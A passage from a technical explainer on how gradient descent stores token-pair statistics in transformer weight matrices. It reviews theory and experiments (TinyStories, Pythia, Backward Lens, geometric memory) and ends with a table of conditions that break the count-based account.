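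In the four-token example, recall of the four main pairs is already 100% after the first step with η = 10. The divergence, averaged under the true probabilities, has fallen from 1.23 to 0.46. Weighting the inputs by frequency would give only 0.24, because the worst-predicted input, "on", is also the rarest.

A matrix can do well on both probes without frequency weighting. Recall requires only that the right score be highest, whatever its size. The divergence reaches zero when the scores equal log p(y|x) plus a constant, which happens at the end of training rather than the start. The probes test whether a matrix stores the right pairs, but only the table comparison tests whether the counts set the coefficients.

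### A theorem with a short window

Im and colleagues give an explicit bound on how far the output matrix of an attention-only transformer can stray from the counts. Let C be the table of count-based coefficients. After s steps of gradient descent from zero,

‖W − sηC‖ ≤ 3(sη)²

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The guarantee holds as long as

sη ≤ min(5/(8√T), 1/(12L))

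for sequences of T tokens and a model with L layers. It also requires at least 500 tokens in the vocabulary, at least 60 in each sequence, and no more than √T/4 layers. A version for small random initial weights gives the same bound with high probability.

The proof is by induction. If the bound holds after s steps, the scores are still small and the model's probabilities are close to 1/N. The next negative gradient differs from C by at most 5sη, so the step adds at most 5sη² to the error. The total error is then at most 3s²η² + 5sη², which is less than 3(s + 1)²η², so the bound holds after s + 1 steps.

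For T = 256 and two layers, the two limits on sη are 5/128 ≈ 0.039 and 1/24 ≈ 0.042, so the guaranteed window ends at about 0.039. With a learning rate of 0.005, the window covers seven steps.

The bound can be weak even inside the window. The predicted matrix has size sη‖C‖, so the relative error is at most 3sη/‖C‖. In a large vocabulary, no pair makes up much of the text, and ‖C‖ is small. If ‖C‖ were 0.05, the bound at the end of the window would allow an error more than twice as large as the prediction, and guaranteeing a relative error below 10% would require sη below 0.0017.

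The margin equation suggests that agreement should last far longer than the theorem's limits. With 3,000 possible outputs and orthonormal embeddings, an input that fills 5% of positions and has a single continuation stays within about 10% of the counts until sη is near 170. The theorem's limits are short because they have to cover the worst case in every layer at once, so experiments are needed to measure how long the counts remain accurate in practice.

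### Training on children's stories

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer attention-only transformer on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English. They kept the 3,000 most common words and punctuation marks and dropped every story that contained anything else. The training set had 65,536 sequences of 200 tokens, and each batch had 2,048 sequences, so one pass through the data (an epoch) took 32 steps. They computed the predicted matrices from the first batch alone.

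For this model the theorem covers sη up to 0.028. That is five steps at a learning rate of 0.005, and less than one step at 0.05. The measured agreement lasted for thousands of steps:

| Learning rate | Stage of training | sη | Cosine similarity with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Lowest value in 100 epochs | up to 16 | 0.998 (output), 0.999 (value), 0.999 (attention) |
| 0.05 | After 30 epochs | 48 | at least 0.9 for all matrices |
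| 0.05 | After 100 epochs | 160 | above 0.7 for all matrices |

The run with the small learning rate is an easy test because the model's predictions stayed close to uniform, so the gradient hardly changed. By the margin equation, a word that fills 5% of positions and always has the same successor would reach a margin of only 0.8 by the end, which gives that successor a probability of 0.07%. The faster run is a harder test because its loss fell from 8.00, the value for uniform predictions over 3,000 tokens, to 5.35.

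A second experiment on the faster run tested whether the predicted part of each matrix matters for the model's output. Im and colleagues found the multiple of the predicted matrix closest to the trained one, subtracted it from the trained matrix, and measured the loss again. Doing this to the output matrix raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29, which is worse than uniform guessing, so the rest of that matrix, which the counts don't explain, is of no use without the predicted part. The loss rose to between 6.19 and 6.53 when they did this to a single layer's value matrix, and to at most 5.36 when they did it to a single layer's attention weights.

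Neither experiment separates the effect of word pairs from that of overall word frequency. Im and colleagues compare the weights with a count table that contains both, and not with a frequency-only table. Some of the count table's largest entries clearly reflect pairs, though. The words most strongly associated with "red" include "ball", "dress", "car" and "truck". The result also doesn't depend on using whole words as tokens. With 10,000 sub-word tokens and a learning rate of 0.005, the output matrix kept a similarity of at least 0.998 over ten epochs.

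The theory and these experiments use one-hot embeddings, which produce no crosstalk. Their close agreement is evidence for the predicted coefficients, but the experiments don't test storage with nearly orthogonal embeddings.

### Small transformers with random embeddings

Experiments from 2023 and 2024 do use overlapping embeddings. In 2023, Bietti and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 256 characters, drawn from 65 distinct characters with random embeddings of dimension 128. Most characters followed the pair frequencies of Shakespeare's text, while a few trigger characters each had a successor that changed from one sequence to the next. They trained the model using gradient descent with momentum, on batches of 512 new sequences.

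The feed-forward matrix learned the Shakespeare pairs quickly. The divergence between its predictions and the true pair probabilities dropped sharply in the first iterations, as did the loss on ordinary characters. The model took longer to learn to copy the successor of a trigger. The second attention layer's output matrix soon scored well on the recall probe, but this improved the copied predictions only a little until the attention weights also focused on the right tokens.

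Runs with some layers frozen confirm the order of learning predicted from the gradients. The output matrix learned the correct associations even with the attention weights frozen, but the attention weights learned nothing when the output matrix was frozen. The output matrix learned faster at larger dimensions, and at d = 128 it needed only a few iterations with a well-chosen learning rate.

The trained weights also show signs of frequency weighting. In the attention matrix that matches a trigger with its earlier occurrence, associations were generally weaker for capital letters than for lower-case letters, which appear more often and served more often as triggers. In the output matrix, where every character was equally likely to be the answer, associations had roughly equal strength. Both matrices belong to the same model, so the difference is consistent with an association's strength depending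 on how often training used it.

Later in training, probe results for the feed-forward and attention output matrices became slightly worse, even as the model as a whole kept learning. Bietti and colleagues suspect that the feed-forward matrix had begun to use information from the attention layer, so the list of expected pairs no longer described its task.

Freezing the embeddings doesn't seem to have been essential. In one run, Bietti and colleagues trained every parameter, replaced the linear feed-forward matrix with a nonlinear layer, and added normalisation. The probes, now computed with the changing embeddings, behaved much as before. However, these tests used only a fraction of the associative memory's capacity. A 128-dimensional matrix can hold about 350 one-to-one pairs as a simple Hebbian sum, and the output matrix had to store only 65.

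In 2024, Cabannes and colleagues followed individual margins in a similar transformer with 64 tokens. They used the same 16,384 sequences at every step, which removed the noise from changing batches. When they trained only the output matrix, at d = 64, the margins generally rose over 40 steps. Larger learning rates, up to 200, lowered the loss faster but made some margins oscillate and the loss spike.

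Training the attention matrices at the same time made the early oscillations stronger. Once attention had settled on the right positions, the output matrix received cleaner inputs and the margins rose together. Increasing the dimension from 64 to 128 sped up convergence, as expected if overlaps between embeddings cause the interference. But all the copied tokens were about equally common, so the similar growth of their margins is only weak evidence about the effect of frequency. In a separate simulation of a single matrix with five tokens of unequal frequency, the margins of the more common tokens grew faster.

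### Comparing the counts with Pythia

A practical language model doesn't contain a table with one entry per pair of tokens, so Im and colleagues made a less direct comparison for Pythia-1.4B, a model whose developers released many of its training checkpoints. They passed each token through the model on its own, collected its vector after every layer, and computed a table of covariances that shows how similarly the model represents any two tokens.

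The prediction came from the formula for the value matrices, which combines the pair counts with a table of how often one token appears anywhere before another. In TinyStories, this second table links "fish" with "pond", "lake" and "water". For Pythia, Im and colleagues computed both tables from 100,000 samples of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and compared the predicted covariances with those measured in the model.

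Early in training, the agreement was strong in every layer for the token vectors, and in every layer except the first for the attention weights. It then declined gradually, starting in the earlier layers, but much of it persisted for a long time. Attention heads in a middle layer diverged from one another sooner than those in an early or late layer. Results for the token vectors and the attention weights were very similar on FineWeb, a second set of web pages.

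The Pythia comparison is weaker evidence for the coefficient formula than the TinyStories result. Two tokens can have similar vectors even if the model doesn't store any particular pair at the predicted strength, and a table of covariances doesn't record which output belongs to which input. Pythia's training also used Adam, while the theorem assumes plain gradient descent. Still, the comparison shows that statistics counted from a corpus describe much of the early structure of a full-sized model.

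### Reading gradients as tokens

In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) examined the weight updates directly. They translated the gradients of GPT-2 and Llama 2 into tokens by comparing the vectors in those gradients with the output embeddings. They took 100 prompts from a dataset of factual statements, and for each one they chose a new answer and computed a single gradient, without an optimiser such as Adam.

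For a prompt of n tokens, the gradient of a feed-forward matrix is a sum of n outer products, one per position. In every layer except the last, this gradient had rank n in more than 98.5% of cases. In the last layer it had rank one, because no later attention layer can carry the error back from the final position to the others.

When the new answer to "Obama grew up in" was "Paris", the error vectors in most layers of GPT-2 pointed away from the embedding of "Paris", so a step against the gradient adds that embedding to the matrix. This matches the error signal in the gradient formula, where the correct token has by far the largest weight. The signal reaches the lower layers through the residual stream, which passes errors backwards as well as information forwards. Some vectors corresponded to related words such as "Macron", and those in the lowest layers were harder to interpret. Most token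 positions contributed almost nothing, and the largest updates came from the subject's tokens in the early layers and from the last token around the second quarter of the layers.

Katz and colleagues then wrote the expected outer product into the weights without computing a gradient. They added a multiple of u_y h^T to one feed-forward matrix in the largest GPT-2 model, where u_y is the output embedding of the new answer and h is the matrix's input at the end of the prompt. In 1,000 tests, this Hebbian update changed the answer to the given prompt about as reliably as the leading editing methods of the time. One of them, ROME, was better at carrying the change over to paraphrases and at leaving other facts unchanged.

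The experiment supports the outer-product form in models with learned embeddings, at least in the upper layers. It doesn't test the frequency weighting, because each edit uses one example and starts from a trained model.

### Word frequency before word pairs

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 pretraining checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They correlated each model's log-probabilities for a large set of words in natural sentences with those from n-gram counts, which predict a word from the n − 1 words before it. The correlation peaked first for overall word frequency, then for pair counts, and then for longer sequences. As each new correlation rose, the earlier ones fell, and they fell further in larger models.

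Because transformers learn token frequencies before token pairs, the earliest checkpoints may agree with a pair table mainly through the frequencies it contains, which makes the frequency-only baseline important. This order follows from the gradient if the input vectors share a common component. Suppose "of" fills 3% of positions, and a certain noun fills 0.1% and is followed by "of" half the time. At the first step, the shared component gets a coefficient of about 0.03 for "of", whereas the pair gets about 0.0005. The model can therefore learn that "of" is common long before it learns that "of" often follows this noun.

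The same phases appeared in Mamba and RWKV, two kinds of language model that don't use the transformer's attention. When all three architectures were trained on the same text in the same order, their predictions had a correlation of at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards. So the phases seem to come from the data and the training objective, and we can't use them to identify which matrix in a transformer holds the pairs.

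Measurements inside transformers show a similar sequence. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes five stages that Hoogland and colleagues identified in a small model. The model learned common token pairs first, then common longer patterns. Next it formed attention heads that attend to the previous token, followed by heads that copy from earlier text. The main change in the fifth stage is unknown.

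The gradients of larger models point towards frequency information very early in training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) studied 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. For each of 12 properties, such as a token's frequency or part of speech, they trained a linear probe to predict the property from the model's internal vectors. They measured how much of the loss gradient lay along the probe's directions, relative to random directions, and subtracted the same measure for a probe trained on random labels.

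For most properties, the result stayed near zero during the first 32 steps. The exceptions were token frequency and the probability of a token given the previous one, for which it rose from step 16. Grammatical and semantic properties mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000. This method tracks the directions of the errors but not the inputs that a weight update pairs with them, so it shows when the counts have an influence but doesn't check individual coefficients.

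The pairs remain in the weights even after the model's predictions become less like the pair counts. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) searched checkpoints of Pythia and GPT-2 for subsets of parameters that reproduce pair-based predictions on their own. It found such subsets throughout pretraining, although they needed more parameters at later checkpoints. Their correlation with the pair counts peaked more than 2,000 steps after the full model's did. A drop in the full model's correlation therefore does not show that the stored pairs are gone.

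## Recognising when trained embeddings and other layers break the account

Saturation is only one possible reason a trained matrix stops matching the token counts. The derivation also assumed fixed embeddings, a single linear matrix without normalisation, and inputs that keep the same form throughout training. Ordinary training violates all of these assumptions, and each violation changes the gradient and the measurements in a different way.

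### Embeddings that move

The gradient formula remains correct at every step if we use the embeddings of that step. Let u_y(s) and v_x(s) be the embeddings at step s. If we read the matrix at a later step S, the score of y after x contains the coefficient written at step s multiplied by

[u_y(S)·u_y(s)] [v_x(s)·v_x(S)]

Suppose all these vectors have length 1, and each has rotated until its inner product with its earlier value is 0.8. The old coefficient then contributes only 0.64 of its value to the score, so a table that adds up the coefficients overstates this pair's contribution by more than half.

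Embeddings also turn towards one another. If W is the only route from input to output, a gradient step moves the input embedding v_x by

η p(x) W^T Σ_y [p(y|x) − p̂(y|x)] u_y

Suppose W already stores "on" as the continuation of both "sat" and "lay". Then W^T u_on contains both input embeddings, so a gradient step on the embeddings adds a little of v_lay to v_sat and a little of v_sat to v_lay. The embeddings of words with the same continuation become more alike, and the crosstalk between them is no longer random. It helps the model predict the continuations the words share but makes it worse at predicting the ones they don't.

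In a transformer, the direct path that bypasses W adds a second update to the input embedding of x, η p(x) Σ_y [p(y|x) − p̂(y|x)] u_y. At the start of training, this update is a sum of the output embeddings u_y, weighted by the row of the count table for x.

The effect of this movement depends on the embeddings' initial length. If two tokens each fill 1% of positions and are always followed by the same token y, whose output embedding u_y has length 1, then ten steps with η = 1 add about 0.1 u_y to each input embedding. If the input embeddings started with length 1, this shared part adds about 0.01 to their inner product, much less than the typical random overlap of 0.088 at d = 128. If they started with length 0.01, their cosine similarity after the ten steps is about 0.99.

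### The order in which embeddings pick up statistics

In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) analyse embeddings that start small. They describe each token by a series of probability tables. The order-0 table gives the distribution of correct answers when the token is in the input. The order-1 table gives the joint distribution of the answer and one other token in the context, and each further order adds another context token.

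In a feed-forward network that sums the embeddings of its input tokens, the gradient of an embedding is a sum of terms, one for each order. Each additional context token adds an embedding factor to the term. If the embedding entries start with size d^(−γ), with γ above 1/2, the order-m term is initially about d^(−mγ) times the size of the order-0 term. For d = 128 and γ = 1, the order-1 term starts at about 1/128 of the size of the order-0 term. This difference disappears as the embeddings grow.

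Two arithmetic tasks show this order. When the network learned to add two numbers, the number embeddings first formed a line, as expected from the distribution of sums that each number can produce, and odd and even numbers separated later. In the other task, the answer was x_1 + x_2 + 1 modulo N, so every number had the same distribution of answers. Early training pushed all the number embeddings in nearly the same direction, and the network made little progress until the order-1 statistics took effect. Fixed random embeddings did better at first because they kept the numbers distinct. So training the embeddings can temporarily destroy the near-orthogonality that storage depends on.

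Yao and colleagues also trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens. For the 200 most frequent tokens, they compared the similarity of the embeddings with the similarity of the next-token distributions. The correlation rose quickly from near zero, peaked at the beginning of training, then declined to a stable level above zero. A probe based on order-1 statistics predicted the similarities between held-out tokens with low error for the rest of training. But Yao and colleagues refitted the probe at each checkpoint, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made from counts alone.

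The early peak means that pair counts remain useful when the embeddings are trainable. They predict the first changes in both the embeddings and W.

### Geometric memory

Trained embeddings can also store the pairs themselves, in place of the weight matrix. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues distinguish two ways to memorise pairs. In an associative memory, the embeddings are arbitrary, and only tokens that occurred together get a high score. In a geometric memory, the arrangement of the embeddings encodes the relations. In the simplest geometric memory, the score of y after x is the inner product of their embeddings, which can be high even if the two tokens never occurred together.

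Noroozizadeh and colleagues' main task uses a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length lead from a central node. Each node is a token. The model memorises the edges in both directions as pairs of tokens. It also learns to find paths by naming the first node after the centre when given the node at the end of a path. They trained a standard transformer and Mamba on all the edges and on the answers for 75% of the paths. On the remaining paths, both architectures reached accuracies of up to 100%, with graphs of up to 50,000 nodes.

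This result is hard to explain with a table of neighbours. The model would have to look up the previous node up to ten times in a row before producing its first output, with no training signal for the intermediate steps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that learning to chain these lookups should take time exponential in the path length, and models with frozen embeddings did fail at the task.

The trained embeddings suggest how the model avoids the problem. Although no edge joined the first and last nodes of a path, their embeddings were more similar than those of nodes from different paths. If all the nodes on a path lie close together, the model only has to choose the neighbour of the centre that is most similar to the end node. The same pattern appeared in models trained on edges alone, so the path-finding examples didn't cause it.

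Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several obvious explanations on smaller graphs:

- **Lack of capacity.** With frozen embeddings and one trainable layer, the same architectures memorised all the edges, so they had room for a lookup table. The geometry also appeared without weight decay or dropout.
- **Ease of learning.** On a small path-star graph, gradient descent found the lookup table in two steps, while the geometry took about 100.
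- **Compactness.** For sparse graphs such as the path-star, a lookup table needs at most about twice as much storage as the geometry.

They found a partial explanation in a simpler model that has no intermediate matrix and scores pairs by the inner product of their embeddings. Its embeddings settled into the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph's connections. Repeatedly multiplying this matrix by itself counts longer and longer walks through the graph, and the same eigenvectors dominate the result, so they contain information about nodes that are many steps apart.

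The transformer's embeddings resembled this arrangement but were less orderly, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute to some remaining associative storage. The simpler model can't explain why a deeper network moves from one form of storage to the other, because it has no lookup table. They leave that question open.

The count-based account holds at the start of these runs, since the two-step lookup table is the sum of outer products that it predicts. Later in training, a token pair can have a high score even if W contributes little to that score.

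It is unclear how common geometric memory is. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) trained small transformers to memorise 60-node graphs with at least 99.9% accuracy. They then correlated the distances between the nodes' final-layer vectors with the number of steps between the nodes in the graph. The correlation was only 0.04 for one-way chains and cycles, 0.33 for graphs in which every node has three neighbours, and 0.63 for small-world graphs, which combine local connections with random long-range ones. They conclude that geometry appears only when the graph and the task make the nodes sufficiently distinguishable.

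The gradient may also explain the low correlations. In a one-way chain, no two nodes have the same successor, so the count table doesn't cause gradient descent to bring neighbours together. In a two-way cycle, nodes two steps apart share a neighbour, but adjacent nodes don't. Noroozizadeh and colleagues sometimes observed the corresponding zigzag arrangement, where adjacent nodes are far apart and nodes two steps apart are close. A correlation with path length can miss this structure. Reddy and colleagues found the same overall pattern with two-way edges, but acknowledge that other probes might reveal organisation that theirs missed. Their largest models had about 1.7 million parameters, so the results may not apply to practical language models.

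### A matrix that is a product of two

In an attention head, the value and output matrices train together, and only their product connects the inputs to the outputs. Let W = PQ, where P has d rows and r columns and Q has r rows and d columns. Let G = Σ c(x, y) u_y v_x^T be the negative gradient with respect to the whole product, with c(x, y) the usual count-based coefficients. By the chain rule, one step gives

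P_1 = P_0 + η G Q_0^T

Q_1 = Q_0 + η P_0^T G

Each factor again receives a sum of outer products. P stores the output embedding u_y with the vector Q_0 v_x, and Q stores P_0^T u_y with the input embedding v_x. Multiplying the two factors gives

P_1 Q_1 = P_0 Q_0 + η (G Q_0^T Q_0 + P_0 P_0^T G) + η² G Q_0^T P_0^T G

If the starting entries are random with variance 1/d, both Q_0^T Q_0 and P_0 P_0^T are close to r/d times the identity matrix when read through the embeddings. The middle term is therefore about 2η(r/d) G, which contains the same pairs in the same proportions as before. The other two terms combine unrelated random vectors, so they add only small random scores. Bietti and colleagues give this argument and rescale the product by d/(2r) to recover the original coefficients.

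A small inner dimension r makes the copy noisier. For the correct input, the overlap created by the factors gives a wrong output a score of about 1/(2√r) relative to the right one. For d = 4,096 and r = 128, this is 0.044, compared with 0.016 for a single d-by-d matrix. The two factors also can't both start at zero, because then neither would receive a gradient.

The proportions change after the first few steps, since what the factors have already stored amplifies the next write. With orthonormal embeddings, small steps and a constant coefficient c, the score of a pair at time t is

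(r/d) sinh(2ct)

where sinh(z) is (e^z − e^(−z))/2. At first this equals the count-based value of 2(r/d)ct, but it then grows exponentially. When ct is 1 for one pair and 0.1 for another, their scores differ by a factor of 18 instead of 10. A product therefore exaggerates the advantage of common pairs until saturation reduces their coefficients. If a common pair scores *higher* than its count predicts, the matrix may be part of a product. We can improve the prediction by computing G Q^T Q + P P^T G with the factors saved at each checkpoint.

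### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation hardly affects the first write from random weights, but it matters more later in training. If the model rescales W v_x to length 1 before scoring it, the negative gradient, with ℓ_x for the original length of W v_x and n_x for its direction, is

−∇L(W) = Σ_x Σ_y (p(x)/ℓ_x) [p(y|x) − p̂(y|x)] (I − n_x n_x^T) u_y v_x^T

where I is the identity matrix. The factor I − n_x n_x^T is a projection that removes the part of u_y parallel to the current output. If the output already points in the direction of u_y, nothing remains, and the model stops writing this pair even if its prediction error is still large.

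The projection evens out the effect of frequency. Consider inputs with one correct continuation each, orthogonal input embeddings, and a large vocabulary. Every score now lies between −1 and 1, so without further scaling the model never becomes confident and the prediction error stays near 1. If each output starts with length 1 and at right angles to the correct embedding, small steps give the correct token a score of about

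tanh(p(x) t)

where tanh is a function that grows in proportion to its argument at first and then levels off at 1. At t = 100, inputs with frequencies of 10%, 1% and 0.1% have scores of 1.00, 0.76 and 0.10. Their counts have the ratio 100 to 10 to 1. Bietti and colleagues expect normalisation to have this levelling effect, although they don't prove it for a full transformer.

The division by ℓ_x adds to the effect when steps are larger. Each step adds a vector at right angles to W v_x, which makes W v_x longer, so later steps turn it less. Practical versions of normalisation also multiply by a scale factor. RMSNorm, for example, produces vectors of length √d, which allows confident predictions, and ordinary saturation then acts alongside the projection.

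Updates can therefore be small because of saturation, in which case the prediction errors are small too, or because of normalisation, when the error signal points along the current output even though the errors may still be large. Applying the projection and the division to the predicted write corrects for the effect of normalisation. In a full transformer, the final normalisation acts on the whole residual stream, so the correction has to use the residual stream vector instead of W v_x alone.

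### Nonlinear feed-forward layers

A standard feed-forward layer computes W_2 σ(W_1 h), where h is its input and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry. Let a = σ(W_1 h) be the hidden activations and e the error signal at the layer's output. One training position changes the two matrices by

W_2: η e a^T

W_1: η [σ′(W_1 h) ⊙ (W_2^T e)] h^T

where σ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each update is still an outer product of an error and an input, but neither matrix has a fixed embedding on both sides. If no other layer follows, W_2 keeps the output embeddings on the left, but its inputs a change whenever W_1 does. W_1 can keep token embeddings on the right, but the vectors on its left depend on W_2 and on which hidden units are active.

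Even before W_1 changes, the activations overlap more than random embeddings do. σ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The activations are then never negative, so any two tokens' activations have a positive inner product. With a wide random first layer and orthogonal input embeddings, their cosine similarity is 1/π, or about 0.318.

The example with "the", "cat", "sat" and "on" shows the effect. If W_2 starts at zero, each activation vector has length 1, and the output embeddings are orthonormal, one step with η = 1 gives each pair a score of 0.682 times its own coefficient plus 0.318 times the sum of its column in the coefficient table. After "on", "the" gets 0.682 × 0.0375 − 0.318 × 0.20 = −0.038, while "cat" gets −0.682 × 0.0125 + 0.318 × 0.15 = 0.039. The model therefore wrongly predicts "cat" after "on", although the other three main pairs can still be read from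 W_2. Subtracting the common part of the activations before reading W_2 makes "on the" readable again.

Hidden units also provide extra storage. Vural and colleagues study a layer with m hidden units, whose first matrix stays at its random starting values while the second is trained. The product m times d must be at least about N, up to logarithms, so a wide layer can compensate for a small embedding dimension. The random first matrix adds its own noise when the model has to find one informative token among T. Overcoming this noise requires at least about N T²/(d√m) examples, again up to logarithms, so making the layer four times as wide halves this requirement. Vural and colleagues also prove that part of the trade-off between data and dimension remains for any method that uses only gradients from the untrained model, however it processes them.

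Nonlinearity also changes which associations a layer can learn. Yao and colleagues trained networks with a K-th power nonlinearity on modular sums of L numbers, where no smaller group of the numbers provides any information about the answer. The networks could learn the task only when K was at least L. When K was smaller, their number embeddings collapsed into a single direction. For such tasks, the prediction has to be based on counts of whole combinations instead of single tokens.

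### Inputs that change as attention sharpens

As attention narrows from a uniform average to a few tokens, the gradient of the layer's output matrix still has the form given in Lemma 2, but the average inputs in that formula change even if the training data stay the same.

These changes can make the early writes almost irrelevant. Suppose the correct token has an attention weight of 1/256 for 1,000 steps and then 0.9 for 100 steps, with the same prediction error throughout. The first 1,000 steps add 3.9 units to the pair's coefficient and the last 100 add 90, so about 96% of the final coefficient comes from the last 100 steps.

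Attention also determines which embeddings continue to change. Yao and colleagues tested this with sequences that contained one informative number among irrelevant ones. The embeddings of the informative numbers separated into odd and even groups, as the task required. The attention weights of the irrelevant numbers soon fell to almost zero, and their embeddings almost stopped changing. So a token can be frequent in the corpus and still have little effect on later updates.

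With several layers or heads, a pair is also harder to locate. Im and colleagues derive the same leading formula for every attention layer, so the counts don't favour one layer over another at the start. When Bietti and colleagues trained a two-layer model with four heads per layer, mostly one head in the first layer learned to attend to the previous token, but several heads in the second layer shared the copying. A weak association in one head may therefore mean that other heads store the rest. Removing individual heads and measuring the change in the model's predictions can distinguish this from a failure to learn the pair.

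The table lists a sign of failure and a remedy for each assumption:

| Assumption | Sign of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings stay fixed | Embeddings turn away from their starting directions, and related tokens overlap by much more than 1/√d | Compute each write with the embeddings of its own step, then read the total with the current ones |
| W stores the pairs | A pair keeps a high score without W, or tokens that never occurred together have similar embeddings | Measure the direct path separately and compare with a run that has frozen embeddings |
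| W is a single matrix | Common pairs score higher than their counts predict, with more crosstalk than d alone would cause | Predict the change from both saved factors |
| There is no normalisation | Updates shrink while prediction errors remain large | Apply the projection and the division by length to the predicted write |
| The layer is linear | Hidden activations share a large common part, or combinations of tokens have their own answers | Use the measured activations, subtract their common part, and count combinations where necessary |
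| Inputs keep the same form | The average input for each output token changes although the data don't | Recompute the averages with the attention weights at each checkpoint |
| One matrix holds each pair | The pair is weak in every individual head but the model predicts it well | Add up the contributions of all heads and layers, and test them by removal |
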